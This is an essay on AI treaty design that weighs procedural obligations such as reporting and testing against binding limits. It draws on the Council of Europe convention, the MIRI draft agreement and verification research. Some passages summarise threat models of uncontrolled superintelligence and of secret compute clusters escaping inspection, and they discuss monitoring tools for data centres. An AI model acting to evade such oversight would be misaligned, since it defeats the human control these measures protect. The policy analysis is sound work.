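# The objection that AI agreements which begin with procedure put off binding limits until too late

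## Procedural and substantive obligations in AI agreements

Some obligations in international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are procedural: governments must report what companies are building, test it, tell other governments about accidents, and attend meetings. Others are substantive and would restrict the technology itself, for instance by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, or by banning a type of system. Many proposals for an AI treaty begin with the procedural obligations and leave the restrictions to later negotiation. Critics of these procedural-first agreements object that they tend to stop at the first stage, and that AI advances too fast for the second stage to arrive in time. Supporters see the early obligations as groundwork without which few governments would accept any limit.

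The dispute leans on a handful of terms from treaty law, and people on both sides use them loosely.

### Duties about process and duties about outcomes

A procedural obligation is a duty to share information or follow a process, such as reporting, notifying, consulting, assessing or meeting. A state satisfies it by taking the required step, whatever happens afterwards. A substantive obligation, or limit, is a duty to reach or avoid an outcome.

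A treaty could regulate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, with either kind of obligation. A procedural rule might require each party to notify the others thirty days before anyone on its territory starts a training run above 10^27 operations. A state that sends the notice on time has complied, even if the company then trains a model with a hundred times that amount. A substantive rule might forbid parties to allow any run above 10^27 operations, which would make the same run a breach regardless of notice. Similarly, a duty to test new models for their ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to share the results, is procedural, while a duty to keep models that fail the test off the market is substantive.

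An obligation that contains a number is not necessarily a substantive limit. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and attaches duties concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" to such models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The threshold determines who owes these duties, but developers may still train models above it.

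Vaguer wording is harder to sort. Treaties are full of duties to "take appropriate measures" against some harm, which sound like duties about outcomes but leave each state to decide what is appropriate. A rough test is to ask whether a state could do everything the text requires while AI development on its territory carried on exactly as before. If it could, the duty is not a limit in any sense that matters to this dispute. (The test concerns the duty and not its effects. Companies may well behave differently once they know that other governments will read about their work.)

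Both procedural and substantive obligations can be binding or voluntary. A state owes a binding obligation in law, under a treaty in force, while a voluntary one rests on a declaration or a pledge.

| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | A treaty in force requires each party to notify the others of any training run above a set size | A treaty in force forbids parties to allow any training run above that size |
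| **Voluntary** | Governments declare that they intend to notify each other of such runs | Governments declare that they intend to prevent such runs |

Arguments about AI treaties often confuse whether an obligation is binding (the rows) with whether it is procedural or substantive (the columns). "Binding rules on AI" sounds like a description of substantive limits, but a treaty with nothing but reporting duties can fit it. A voluntary pledge not to build some dangerous system sounds weak, but it commits a government to giving up more than a binding duty to file a report does. Making a voluntary reporting duty binding moves it up a row, but the duty is still procedural. The objection concerns escalation, the move from procedural obligations to substantive limits, so a critic can accept that a procedural treaty is fully binding without weakening the objection.

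Even binding procedural obligations are rather rare in domestic law. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union (EU), and found that only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. None of the twenty except the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Evaluation is a procedural obligation, so a treaty that only made it compulsory would still go beyond what nearly all of these governments now require at home.

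### How a framework convention works

States that begin with general duties usually do so through a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions and leaves specific duties to later treaties under it, called protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas describe this as a two-step regulatory process in which states first accept "underspecified obligations" and then specify them through protocols.

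The process starts like that of any other treaty. Governments negotiate a text, adopt it to fix the wording, and sign it to signal that they intend to join. Each state then ratifies it by formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Once enough states have ratified, the convention enters into force and binds only those states. From that date, its general duties are law, even in their vague form. Villalobos and Maas give typical examples, such as duties to take "measures" or "steps", or to develop policies and strategies, in pursuit of the treaty's aims.

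A framework convention also sets up a conference of the parties and a secretariat. The conference is a meeting of the states that have ratified the convention, where they review how it is working and can start negotiating protocols. The secretariat is a permanent staff that handles administration between meetings.

A protocol must then repeat the whole process of negotiation, adoption, ratification and entry into force. Usually only parties to the convention may join a protocol, but they are not obliged to. A state can therefore take part in the conference for decades, in full compliance with the convention, without ever accepting a specific limit. The UN climate convention of 1992 is the best-known treaty built on this plan, and both sides of the AI dispute can draw lessons from it.

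A framework convention can include specific obligations from the start. Villalobos and Maas point to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, whose drafters put detailed rules on moving waste across borders in the convention itself and left the disputed issue of liability to a protocol. They recommend a similar hybrid for AI, with a wide scope and specific obligations wherever states already agree, and warn that without it an AI convention risks being as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions. So when an agreement begins with procedure alone, it is because its negotiators chose that or could get no more, not because the legal form required it.

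### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The organisation describes it on its website as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Once in force, the convention therefore belongs in the upper row of the table, but its column is harder to determine.

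Most of what the convention adds is procedural. Parties must have measures to identify, assess and document the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must make sure people can complain to an authority about AI systems that violate their rights, and must seek to ensure, where the context calls for it, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Each party must also set up or designate a body to oversee compliance, report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and exchange information with the other parties about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

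Article 16 comes closest to setting a limit. Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is a procedural duty about a substantive question. Under the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), each party decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them or take a milder measure. A government can therefore comply fully without banning anything, as long as it makes the assessment.

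Some of the convention's articles do concern outcomes. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with their obligations to protect human rights, and the explanatory report calls the underlying duty "an obligation of result". But states already had these obligations. According to the same report, no provision is meant to create new human rights obligations, and the phrase "adopt or maintain", which recurs in the text, allows a party to rely on laws it passed before the convention existed. Villalobos and Maas likewise judge the convention's obligations mostly redundant with established international rules. Very little of the text is substantive if measured by the change it requires in AI development.

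The convention exempts much of what a limit on advanced AI would need to cover. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters most here, because a cap on training compute would have to apply while the developer is still training the model. The exemption is slightly narrower under the explanatory report, which provides that once a system is available for use, its design and development should in principle comply as well.

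Every party to the convention must address the risks that arise from private AI activity. It may either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, the EU that it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. The explanatory report confirms that the duty to address these risks is binding but that voluntary measures can satisfy it, so a binding duty is not necessarily a strict one.

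These gaps resulted from bargaining, which *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs partly from interviews. The United States would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported this position. The European Commission wanted companies covered by default. American officials argued for including national security, but the Commission had no mandate from EU governments to do so. Many EU members put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text, and a weaker text mattered less to them because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Hoxtell expects the resulting exemptions to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

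No article of the convention deals specifically with the most capable models. The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition covers both a system that screens benefit claims and the largest model in existence, and the convention sets no threshold of compute or capability above which extra duties apply. Villalobos and Maas list the thin treatment of risks from advanced models among its main drawbacks. The drafters' mandate was to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the explanatory report disclaims any intention to regulate AI technologies as such, so the absence of a compute cap is not a failure by the convention's own standard. However, the one binding treaty on AI in general leaves the question of limits on frontier development unresolved.

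The convention's preamble recognises its "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the conference of the parties may consider additions. But the text names no subjects for protocols and sets no dates for negotiating them. Amending the convention itself would be harder still, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

There is no conference yet because the convention is not in force. It enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in late October 2026, but only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU is not a member state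 of the Council, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. The treaty would begin to bind a little over three months after the fifth ratification, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027. The table's upper row is therefore still an aspiration for this convention, more than two years after it opened for signature. By Hoxtell's account, negotiations began in earnest only in the spring of 2023 and ended in March 2024, so ratification has already taken about twice as long as that period of negotiation.

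Wide membership is not assured either. The United States signed on the first day, but Hoxtell considers ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely. China took no part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues note that developers in these two countries build most of the leading general-purpose models.

### The question

A government that wants limits on advanced AI, but cannot yet persuade enough others to accept them, may still be able to get a treaty on notification, testing and incident reports. If the only alternative is no agreement, this procedural treaty looks like a clear gain, and critics have to show why it is not. Signing it might make limits less likely or delay them. Or starting with procedure might eventually lead to limits, but too slowly for the pace of AI development. Supporters have to show that the procedural treaty brings an agreement on limits closer,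 or at least does not push it further away.

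## The case that procedure first means limits too late

Critics seldom spell out their whole case against beginning with a treaty on notification, testing and incident reports. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. An agreement that begins with procedural obligations tends to become a ceiling. States do what the first text requires and go no further.
2. Where states do go on to agree limits, escalation takes years.
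3. AI may become dangerous before those years have passed.
4. Past some point in AI development, limits no longer work.

The critics conclude that states which begin with procedure forfeit the limits.

All four premises are empirical, but testing them requires very different kinds of evidence. The history of other treaties bears on whether minimum commitments become the most that parties will do, and on how long escalation takes. When AI will become dangerous has to be forecast. Whether a late limit could still work is largely a technical question about chips, algorithms and what an inspector can see.

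The critics' conclusion does not depend on the claim about ceilings. Suppose that every procedural agreement eventually led to strict limits, but always after fifteen years. If AI became dangerous after five years and limits stopped working after eight, the limits would still arrive too late. The critics do need the claim that late limits fail. If governments could cap training compute as effectively in 2040 as in 2027, a slow start might do a great deal of harm in the meantime, but governments could still impose the cap. Since the premise about timing is qualified by "may", the critics can conclude only that beginning with procedure risks forfeiting the limits. The size of that risk depends on how likely AI is to advance faster than the negotiations.

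The argument also depends on the usually unstated claim that limits would come sooner, or be more likely to come at all, if states did not begin with procedure. A treaty forfeits limits only if states could otherwise have had them. If no major power would accept a cap today on any terms, a reporting treaty forfeits nothing, and all four premises could be true while the treaty did no harm. The claim about ceilings therefore matters after all, because some of the ways in which a floor can become a ceiling would leave the world further from limits than no agreement would, though others would not.

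### How a floor becomes a ceiling

States may legally do more than a framework convention requires. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for example, lists taxes among the measures that states "may" use to reduce demand and leaves them free to go further. Villalobos and Maas point out that general duties of this kind usually set a minimum and no maximum, so an ambitious government can pass much stricter laws at home. But they warn that other governments may do only the minimum and delay action that global risks urgently require. They cite research that partly attributes slow cuts in emissions to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties.

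Villalobos and Maas describe this as a risk but don't estimate how often it happens. By itself, the risk does little to support the critics' case, because a government that does the bare minimum under a treaty would probably have done no more without one, and under the treaty it at least files its reports.

A treaty's effect on public pressure is more serious. Governments often act on a distant danger because voters, scientists and journalists press them to, and ministers can answer that pressure by pointing to a signed agreement. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist, calls agreements that serve this purpose "empty institutions". The Cairo Review's *COP27* describes these as agreements without substantial, binding regulatory commitments and applies the term to the UN climate conferences. Dimitrov said on the Ecopolitics Podcast that once an institution exists, governments can answer every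 demand for more by saying they have already established something. He said they use it to "neutralize" the pressure for meaningful policy, and that it makes their collective inaction look legitimate.

If Dimitrov is right, an empty institution is worse than none, because it relieves some of the pressure that might have produced limits. It is less clear how many AI agreements the idea covers. A summit declaration in which governments promise to keep talking fits well, but a treaty that obliged states to let foreign inspectors into their data centres would not, even without a cap, because its duties would be binding and some governments would find them painful. The mechanism also works only if people are pressing for limits and are satisfied with what they get.

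In a conference that decides by consensus, any member can block a proposal, so the conference can move only as fast as its least willing member. Suppose that forty states have joined a reporting treaty and thirty-nine of them would now accept a cap on training compute. The fortieth can stop the conference from adopting it. The other thirty-nine remain legally free to agree a cap among themselves, as they were before the treaty. But everyone now expects the conference to settle the subject, and going around it may look like an attempt to break it up. The damage is greatest where the willing states could have made a cap work without the reluctant one. It is much smaller if the reluctant state is the United States or China, because a cap that left out either country would miss a large part of frontier development anyway.

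Companies also adapt to the rules they have. A developer with a duty to report hires people to write the reports, but keeps building data centres and signing supply contracts on the assumption that it may train models of any size. Each year of such investment raises the cost of a later cap, and the firms that would bear that cost have the most reason to lobby against the cap. They can sincerely defend the weak rule as a system that works, since they comply with it. But they would make most of these investments without a treaty. A procedural agreement adds the argument that the industry is already regulated, which is useful in a parliament but probably matters less than the money invested.

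Officials can also mistake activity for progress. Those who run a treaty need results to show for their work, and a procedural treaty gives them meetings, ratifications and national reports, none of which measures whether AI has become less dangerous. The essay in The Cairo Review complains about the celebratory press releases that the UN issues after every climate conference. A foreign ministry with only a few AI specialists may also have nobody left to work on limits once it has staffed the conference, the working groups and the reporting, though this is a loss only if those specialists would otherwise have worked on limits.

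### Stalemate as a reason to expect delay

The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück gives a reason to expect slow escalation that does not depend on how anyone behaves after signing. As Villalobos and Maas report the argument, the need for a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate, because states that agreed on specific duties could have written them into the treaty. The protocol has to settle the dispute that the convention avoided, so negotiating it will also be long and difficult. In *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, Matz-Lück (2009) notes that the ordinary law of treaties governs both conventions and protocols, and concludes that they are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements.

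Villalobos and Maas suggest that stalemate may also explain why most framework conventions lack strong means of implementation, while some treaties on weapons of mass destruction, which regulate a single subject in detail, have them. The dates they collect mostly show the expected delay. The first protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity entered into force ten years after the convention, and another followed eleven years after that. The exception is the protection of the ozone layer, where the protocol entered into force only four months after the convention.

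Matz-Lück's argument only partly helps the critics, though. It supports their premise that escalation takes years, but weakens their unstated claim that beginning with procedure delays the limits. If stalemate causes both the vague convention and the slow protocol, then the vagueness is a symptom of the stalemate, and negotiators who had insisted on limits from the start would have faced the same opponents and might have reached no agreement at all. The argument also has less force where governments begin with procedure for reasons other than disagreement, such as not yet knowing which limit to set.

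### Why a late limit might fail

Villalobos and Maas doubt that the world can safely start with vague duties, because the risks from AI may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give much more detailed reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction if companies built it on the present course. Their report includes a full draft treaty and answers objections, including that governments could wait and pause later.

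They reply that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities, so governments that wait for clear signs of danger may act too late. (Among the forecasts they cite, median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033.) A ban on large training runs also has to come before someone trains a dangerous model. After that, governments would also have to control how people run the model, which requires more invasive monitoring than detecting large-scale training. If the model can do AI research, it may find more efficient algorithms that offset restrictions on hardware. While governments wait, AI chips spread to more places, and states that recognize AI's strategic value may build secret facilities. Scher and colleagues think such facilities probably did not exist on a large scale in 2025.

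Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability about threefold each year. They calculate that a cluster of 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, could perform 10^22 training operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Such a cluster cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. After four years at that rate, matching the ability of a model that once took 10^24 operations would require 3^4 = 81 times less computation, so the same cluster could do it in about nine days instead of two years.

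Small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to locate data centres of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A cap that depends on finding large data centres therefore becomes less effective as the necessary clusters shrink. The threefold figure is an average over past years, and a single invention can exceed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

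These are good reasons to hurry, but most of them describe limits that become more expensive and more intrusive with each year of delay. The only clear point past which no limit could work is the creation of a superintelligence that nobody controls. Short of that, a government that starts late may have to monitor smaller clusters, the use of existing models, or the researchers themselves. Scher and colleagues also treat the problem as a matter of degree, saying that verification would become harder and more costly, and might become impossible. The premise that limits "no longer work" is true of the worst case but overstated for much of what comes before it. Critics can still conclude that putting procedure first makes limits more expensive and less reliable, which is a weaker charge than saying it forfeits them.

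### The MIRI draft agreement

The November 2025 draft reverses the usual order. Each party promises in the first article not to develop superintelligence or permit activities that materially advance toward it. The limits that follow apply from the start.

The United States and China lead the coalition and are the initial members of an Executive Council, which sets policy and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition with both countries in it could bring in nearly all the others through persuasion, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

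The council decides by consensus, which protects whatever the founding text contains. Under a procedural treaty, that rule lets an unwilling state block escalation, but this text contains a ban, so a member that vetoes every proposal leaves the ban in place. The head of the technical body can also change the thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

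The rules on training depend on the number of operations in the run:

| Size of the training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Nothing |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The state reports the run beforehand and gives access to the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 | The state must prevent it, unless the technical body grants an exception for a use it considers safe |

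These thresholds are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when Scher and colleagues wrote, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would ban repeating that run. California's Senate Bill 53 places duties on developers only above a threshold a hundred times higher than the draft's ban. People could keep using existing models, but further training of those models would be capped at 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers partly to allow for improvements in algorithms, and they call the numbers guesses that need further study.

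A cap would have little effect if states could train models in secret, so much of the draft concerns chips. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a facility it has declared to the technical body. It must update its list of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the declared facility and then check how the owners use them. Owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

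The draft also restricts research, though Scher and colleagues admit that doing so is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include the restrictions because AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing power, so capping only one would let AI keep improving through the other. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training across many unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which only to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

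States would enforce all this first with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, by disrupting a superintelligence project through other means. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo beneficial uses of AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. But they judge that a race to superintelligence is riskier overall, and that the present course carries more risk of authoritarianism than their treaty would.

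They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they offer the draft for leaders to take up when that changes. The draft shows in some detail what an agreement that begins with limits might contain, but the charge of forfeiture also requires evidence that states could have one now, which the draft does not provide.

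### The campaigns for prohibition

Other critics have taken the demand for a ban to the public. Scher and colleagues recount that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, renewed the call in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *Time* magazine on 23 September. Miotti urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The phrase "while we still can" in the title implies that governments have only a limited time in which to impose limits.

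The article appeared during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, when AI was a leading subject. Twenty-two countries had just adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, and the UN Secretary-General had called for "responsible pacing". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, responded the following day. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". Aguirre, who leads the institute, asked every country for four things:

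- licences that companies must obtain both before they develop a system and before they release it, on condition that they guarantee it is safe and controllable
- liability for AI companies, and criminal liability for their executives, when systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of making AI more capable
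- exclusion from the national market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

This is a different route from MIRI's. A government can license companies or shut them out of its market under its own laws. This avoids the problem of slow escalation because the government doesn't have to wait for a conference to reach consensus or for other states to ratify a treaty. But a country with a small market and no frontier developer has little hold over a company abroad. President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI earlier that week, so the United States, which has the most direct authority over American developers, was unlikely to join either kind of treaty soon.

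Campaigners responded to a week of declarations with larger demands, so soft agreements evidently do not relieve all public pressure. Dimitrov's mechanism could still affect voters and legislators who follow the subject less closely.

### Rejecting procedure and refusing to stop there

None of these proposals treats procedural steps as harmful in themselves. The MIRI draft includes many, such as registers of chips, advance notice of transfers, and reports on training runs. Scher and colleagues observe that a declaration of assets is often a first step in restrictive treaties. The naval powers listed their warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under the START treaty of 1991. But both treaties also limited the weapons themselves, so those limits did not depend on a later protocol.

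Aguirre called coordination welcome but insufficient. Miotti opposes waiting, which a government could avoid by adopting reporting duties and a prohibition together. Critics can quote Villalobos and Maas's warning about ceilings, but Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention as long as it includes specific obligations from the start. They also allow that any agreement might arguably be better than none.

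The harsher view, that a procedural treaty is worse than no treaty, holds only if something like Dimitrov's account of empty institutions is true of AI. Someone who holds it should advise governments not to sign, because signing would itself relieve the pressure for limits. Someone who objects only to stopping at procedure can advise them to sign and keep pressing for limits, or to sign only if the text already provides a way to reach them. The harsher view also requires evidence that pressure for limits fell because states signed, while the milder one requires only evidence that escalation from procedure to limits is slow and AI develops quickly.

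Scher and colleagues are among the milder critics, and their report shows a difficulty with that position. Because the will for a full halt is missing, an appendix describes a staged route that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures and works up to the complete agreement. They note that arms control has historically developed in stages and that this approach lets governments act today. But it also begins with procedure, and it depends on the states involved moving quickly to stronger measures. According to the same report, each year of delay makes the final agreement harder to verify.

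## The case for beginning with procedure

Defenders of starting with procedure make five main arguments. Governments do not yet know which limit to set. Whatever limit they choose, they will need people and instruments to check it. States that work together on AI may come to want stricter rules. Rival powers that would refuse a cap will still join talks. And where no cap is on offer, rejecting a reporting treaty gains nothing. The arguments about checking and the lack of an alternative hold up fairly well even if AI becomes dangerous within a few years. The arguments that governments will learn which limit to set, and may come to want stricter rules, depend on having time, and critics say there is little.

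### Not knowing which limit to set

A limit must apply to something measurable, usually training compute, but that may be the wrong quantity or may soon become so. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in 2026 that training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year, well above the threefold figure that Scher and colleagues used. At the higher rate, two years after governments agreed a cap of 10^24 operations, it would allow models as capable as those that needed 10^26 at the time of the agreement. A cap on the size of training runs would also do little to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and so acquires much of its ability with little computation.

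Governments could amend the cap, but multilateral treaties are hard to amend. Villalobos and Maas warn that a single detailed treaty might lock in the international law on AI for decades, and that a treaty produced by pressure and rushed compromise might lock in bad law. A framework convention preserves "option value", meaning the ability to decide later with better information. They also appeal to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that governments can easily steer a technology early on, when they do not know what it will do, but by the time they know, people and industries depend on it and it is hard to steer. The dilemma supports the critics at least as well as the defenders, because it implies that delay makes a technology harder to steer.

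The case for beginning with procedure depends partly on how likely it is that waiting to set limits will be too late. Suppose a limit written today has a 40 percent chance of targeting the right quantity, a limit written after five years of research has an 80 percent chance, and a limit on the wrong quantity is useless. Waiting is then more likely to produce a useful limit in time only if the chance that five years is too late is below 50 percent, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The case for waiting is weaker still if governments can correct today's limit along the way. To make such corrections possible, the MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the thresholds at short notice, so a treaty need not be purely procedural to stay flexible.

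The argument from uncertainty works if research will soon show which limit is right and governments will still be able to impose it by then. Fast progress makes both less likely, because it leaves less time and makes the research go out of date. The quantity that best predicts danger in 2027 may not be the one that best predicts it in 2029.

### A convention built to produce protocols quickly

The most developed proposal for an AI framework convention is meant to keep the flexibility without the delay. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a short treaty on aims and principles that states could agree on quickly. It would cover sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and who decides AI's future. The convention would set up a conference of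 the parties and leave most other institutions to protocols, so that disputes about them do not delay the convention itself.

A protocol on safety would come early, because the possible harm is so large, because it might arrive within a few years, and because states may find it easier to agree on avoiding catastrophe than on sharing wealth. The protocol would contain real limits, which would depend on the danger that a system poses to the public worldwide:

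| Assessed risk | Rule under the proposed protocol |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international restriction |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities may issue under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate safety measures exist |

This design separates a political question from a technical one. Governments decide how much risk to accept, much as nuclear regulators typically require a plant's yearly chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000. Scientists then estimate where a given AI system falls, using tests of dangerous abilities or stand-ins such as training compute. The treaty itself doesn't need to include a compute figure that would soon be out of date. Few systems would reach the upper tiers if AI proved easier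 to control than people feared, but many would if it advanced quickly without reliable means of control.

The difficulty then lies in measuring such risks, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that the methods for doing so are at an early stage. They want regulators to act on the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. While that range is wide, the rule would push many systems into the joint laboratory or the banned tier, and the states with leading developers have the most reason to resist the rule.

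Taken alone, the convention is a procedure-first agreement, but the whole package is not if the safety protocol arrives at about the same time. The paper calls for both as soon as possible. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, though it would eventually have to cover everyone. But the paper sets no deadline for the protocol, and its conclusion describes reaching agreement in time as "extremely challenging". Speed has to come from governments' willingness to agree, and the legal form contributes little. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar structure, a single framework instrument with annexes for governments to negotiate, and also leaves the problem of timing unresolved.

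### Building the means to check a limit

Drawing on nuclear arms control, the Institute for Progress argues that states often refuse to enter an agreement unless they can verify that their rivals comply. Its report responds to an open letter of July 2026 in which over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute argues that governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. With only such blunt tools, pacing could amount to a pause. More precise tools would let states restrict the most dangerous work while allowing the rest to continue.

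Researchers are working on several:

- meters inside data centres that record power use and similar signals, from which an inspector can infer what kind of work the chips are doing
- secure components in the chips that confirm particular facts about how their owner uses them
- spot checks that re-run a small part of a data centre's work to see whether the results match
- a trusted AI system that inspects secret material, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped

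None of these is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. The Institute proposes a consortium of government and industry to speed up development, with test hardware, prizes and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. In one proposed competition, teams would run real AI workloads on small clusters and make mock agreements with each other. They would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

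The Institute cites as a precedent Project Vela, an American programme for detecting Soviet nuclear tests. The Pentagon's research agency began it in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not ban underground tests, for which the two sides could not agree on inspections. In that case at least, states' ability to check compliance helped determine which tests they banned.

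Preparation also includes deciding what would justify a limit. The Institute wants the US government's AI testing office to write "if-then" guidelines. Under these, if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk, companies would move staff and computing power from that research to safety research, defences against misuse, or wider use of existing models. The Institute does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines now, but it recommends that American and Chinese officials harmonise their versions and begin discussing which verification technologies to use and whether to audit each other or bring in a third party.

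If time is short, this argument holds up better than the one from uncertainty, because a strict treaty would need the same groundwork. The MIRI draft gives states only 120 days to register their clusters of chips. A government that already kept a chip register would have done most of that work and would be less likely to miss the deadline. But a short timeline does change what to build first. If states want a deal before the new technology works, the Institute expects intelligence agencies to do much of the work, using satellite images and records of chip supply chains.

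However, much of this work does not need a treaty. Of the Institute's 23 recommendations, only the last two are mainly about cooperation with other governments, and the rest are for American companies, agencies and legislators. Many procedural duties would also build nothing useful for a cap. For example, nobody could use a periodic report on AI and human rights to find out where the chips are. The argument from capacity supports registers, common tests and visits by inspectors much more than procedure in general.

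The Institute's programme also has some tension in it. To gain time and bargaining power, the Institute urges the United States to tighten export controls on chips and spy more on Chinese AI companies. Chinese officials may then conclude that a proposal for joint verification is another way to collect intelligence.

### Whether taking part changes what states want

A major power might refuse to accept a cap even if the instruments exist. Defenders can reply that taking part in an agreement changes states' positions, and three bodies of theory offer some support for this.

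In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the law professors Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the managerial view, which holds that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. When states fall short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time that change takes. Chayes and Chayes therefore favored reports, reviews and technical help, with little use of sanctions. A government that has to explain its shortcomings to the same colleagues year after year will usually try to reduce them, because it values its standing among other states. This plausibly explains why governments might take a reporting duty on AI seriously. But it mainly explains how states come to keep promises they have already made, whereas the objection concerns whether they will make stricter ones.

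Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, both scholars of international law, go further and argue that states' interests are not fixed before negotiations begin. In their account, officials and scientists who work together develop a shared understanding of the problem. Rules come to feel obligatory if they grow out of this understanding and are clear, consistent and possible to obey. The political scientist George Downs and colleagues, who labelled this idea "transformational", tested it on environmental agreements. On this view, a convention with few duties can be a good place to start because it brings in states that are not yet convinced.

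Much of this would happen at conferences of the parties. Their decisions are often not law in their own right, but Wiersema argues in *The New International Law-Makers* that they enrich the original treaty duties by "thickening them". Under an AI treaty, a vague duty to test models might come to mean a specific set of tests after several conferences. That would be progress, but the duty would still be procedural, and a state could meet it in full without withholding any model.

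The third theory starts from uncertainty. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes experimentalist governance, in which participants agree on broad goals and leave national or local bodies to pursue them in their own ways. These bodies report their results, their peers review them, and the participants revise the rules based on what they learn. The process stays open to new participants. The paper's examples include the effort to stop tuna fishing from killing dolphins and the ozone protocol. An AI version might set the goal that developers keep control of their systems, let each country choose its own safeguards, and compare the results every year.

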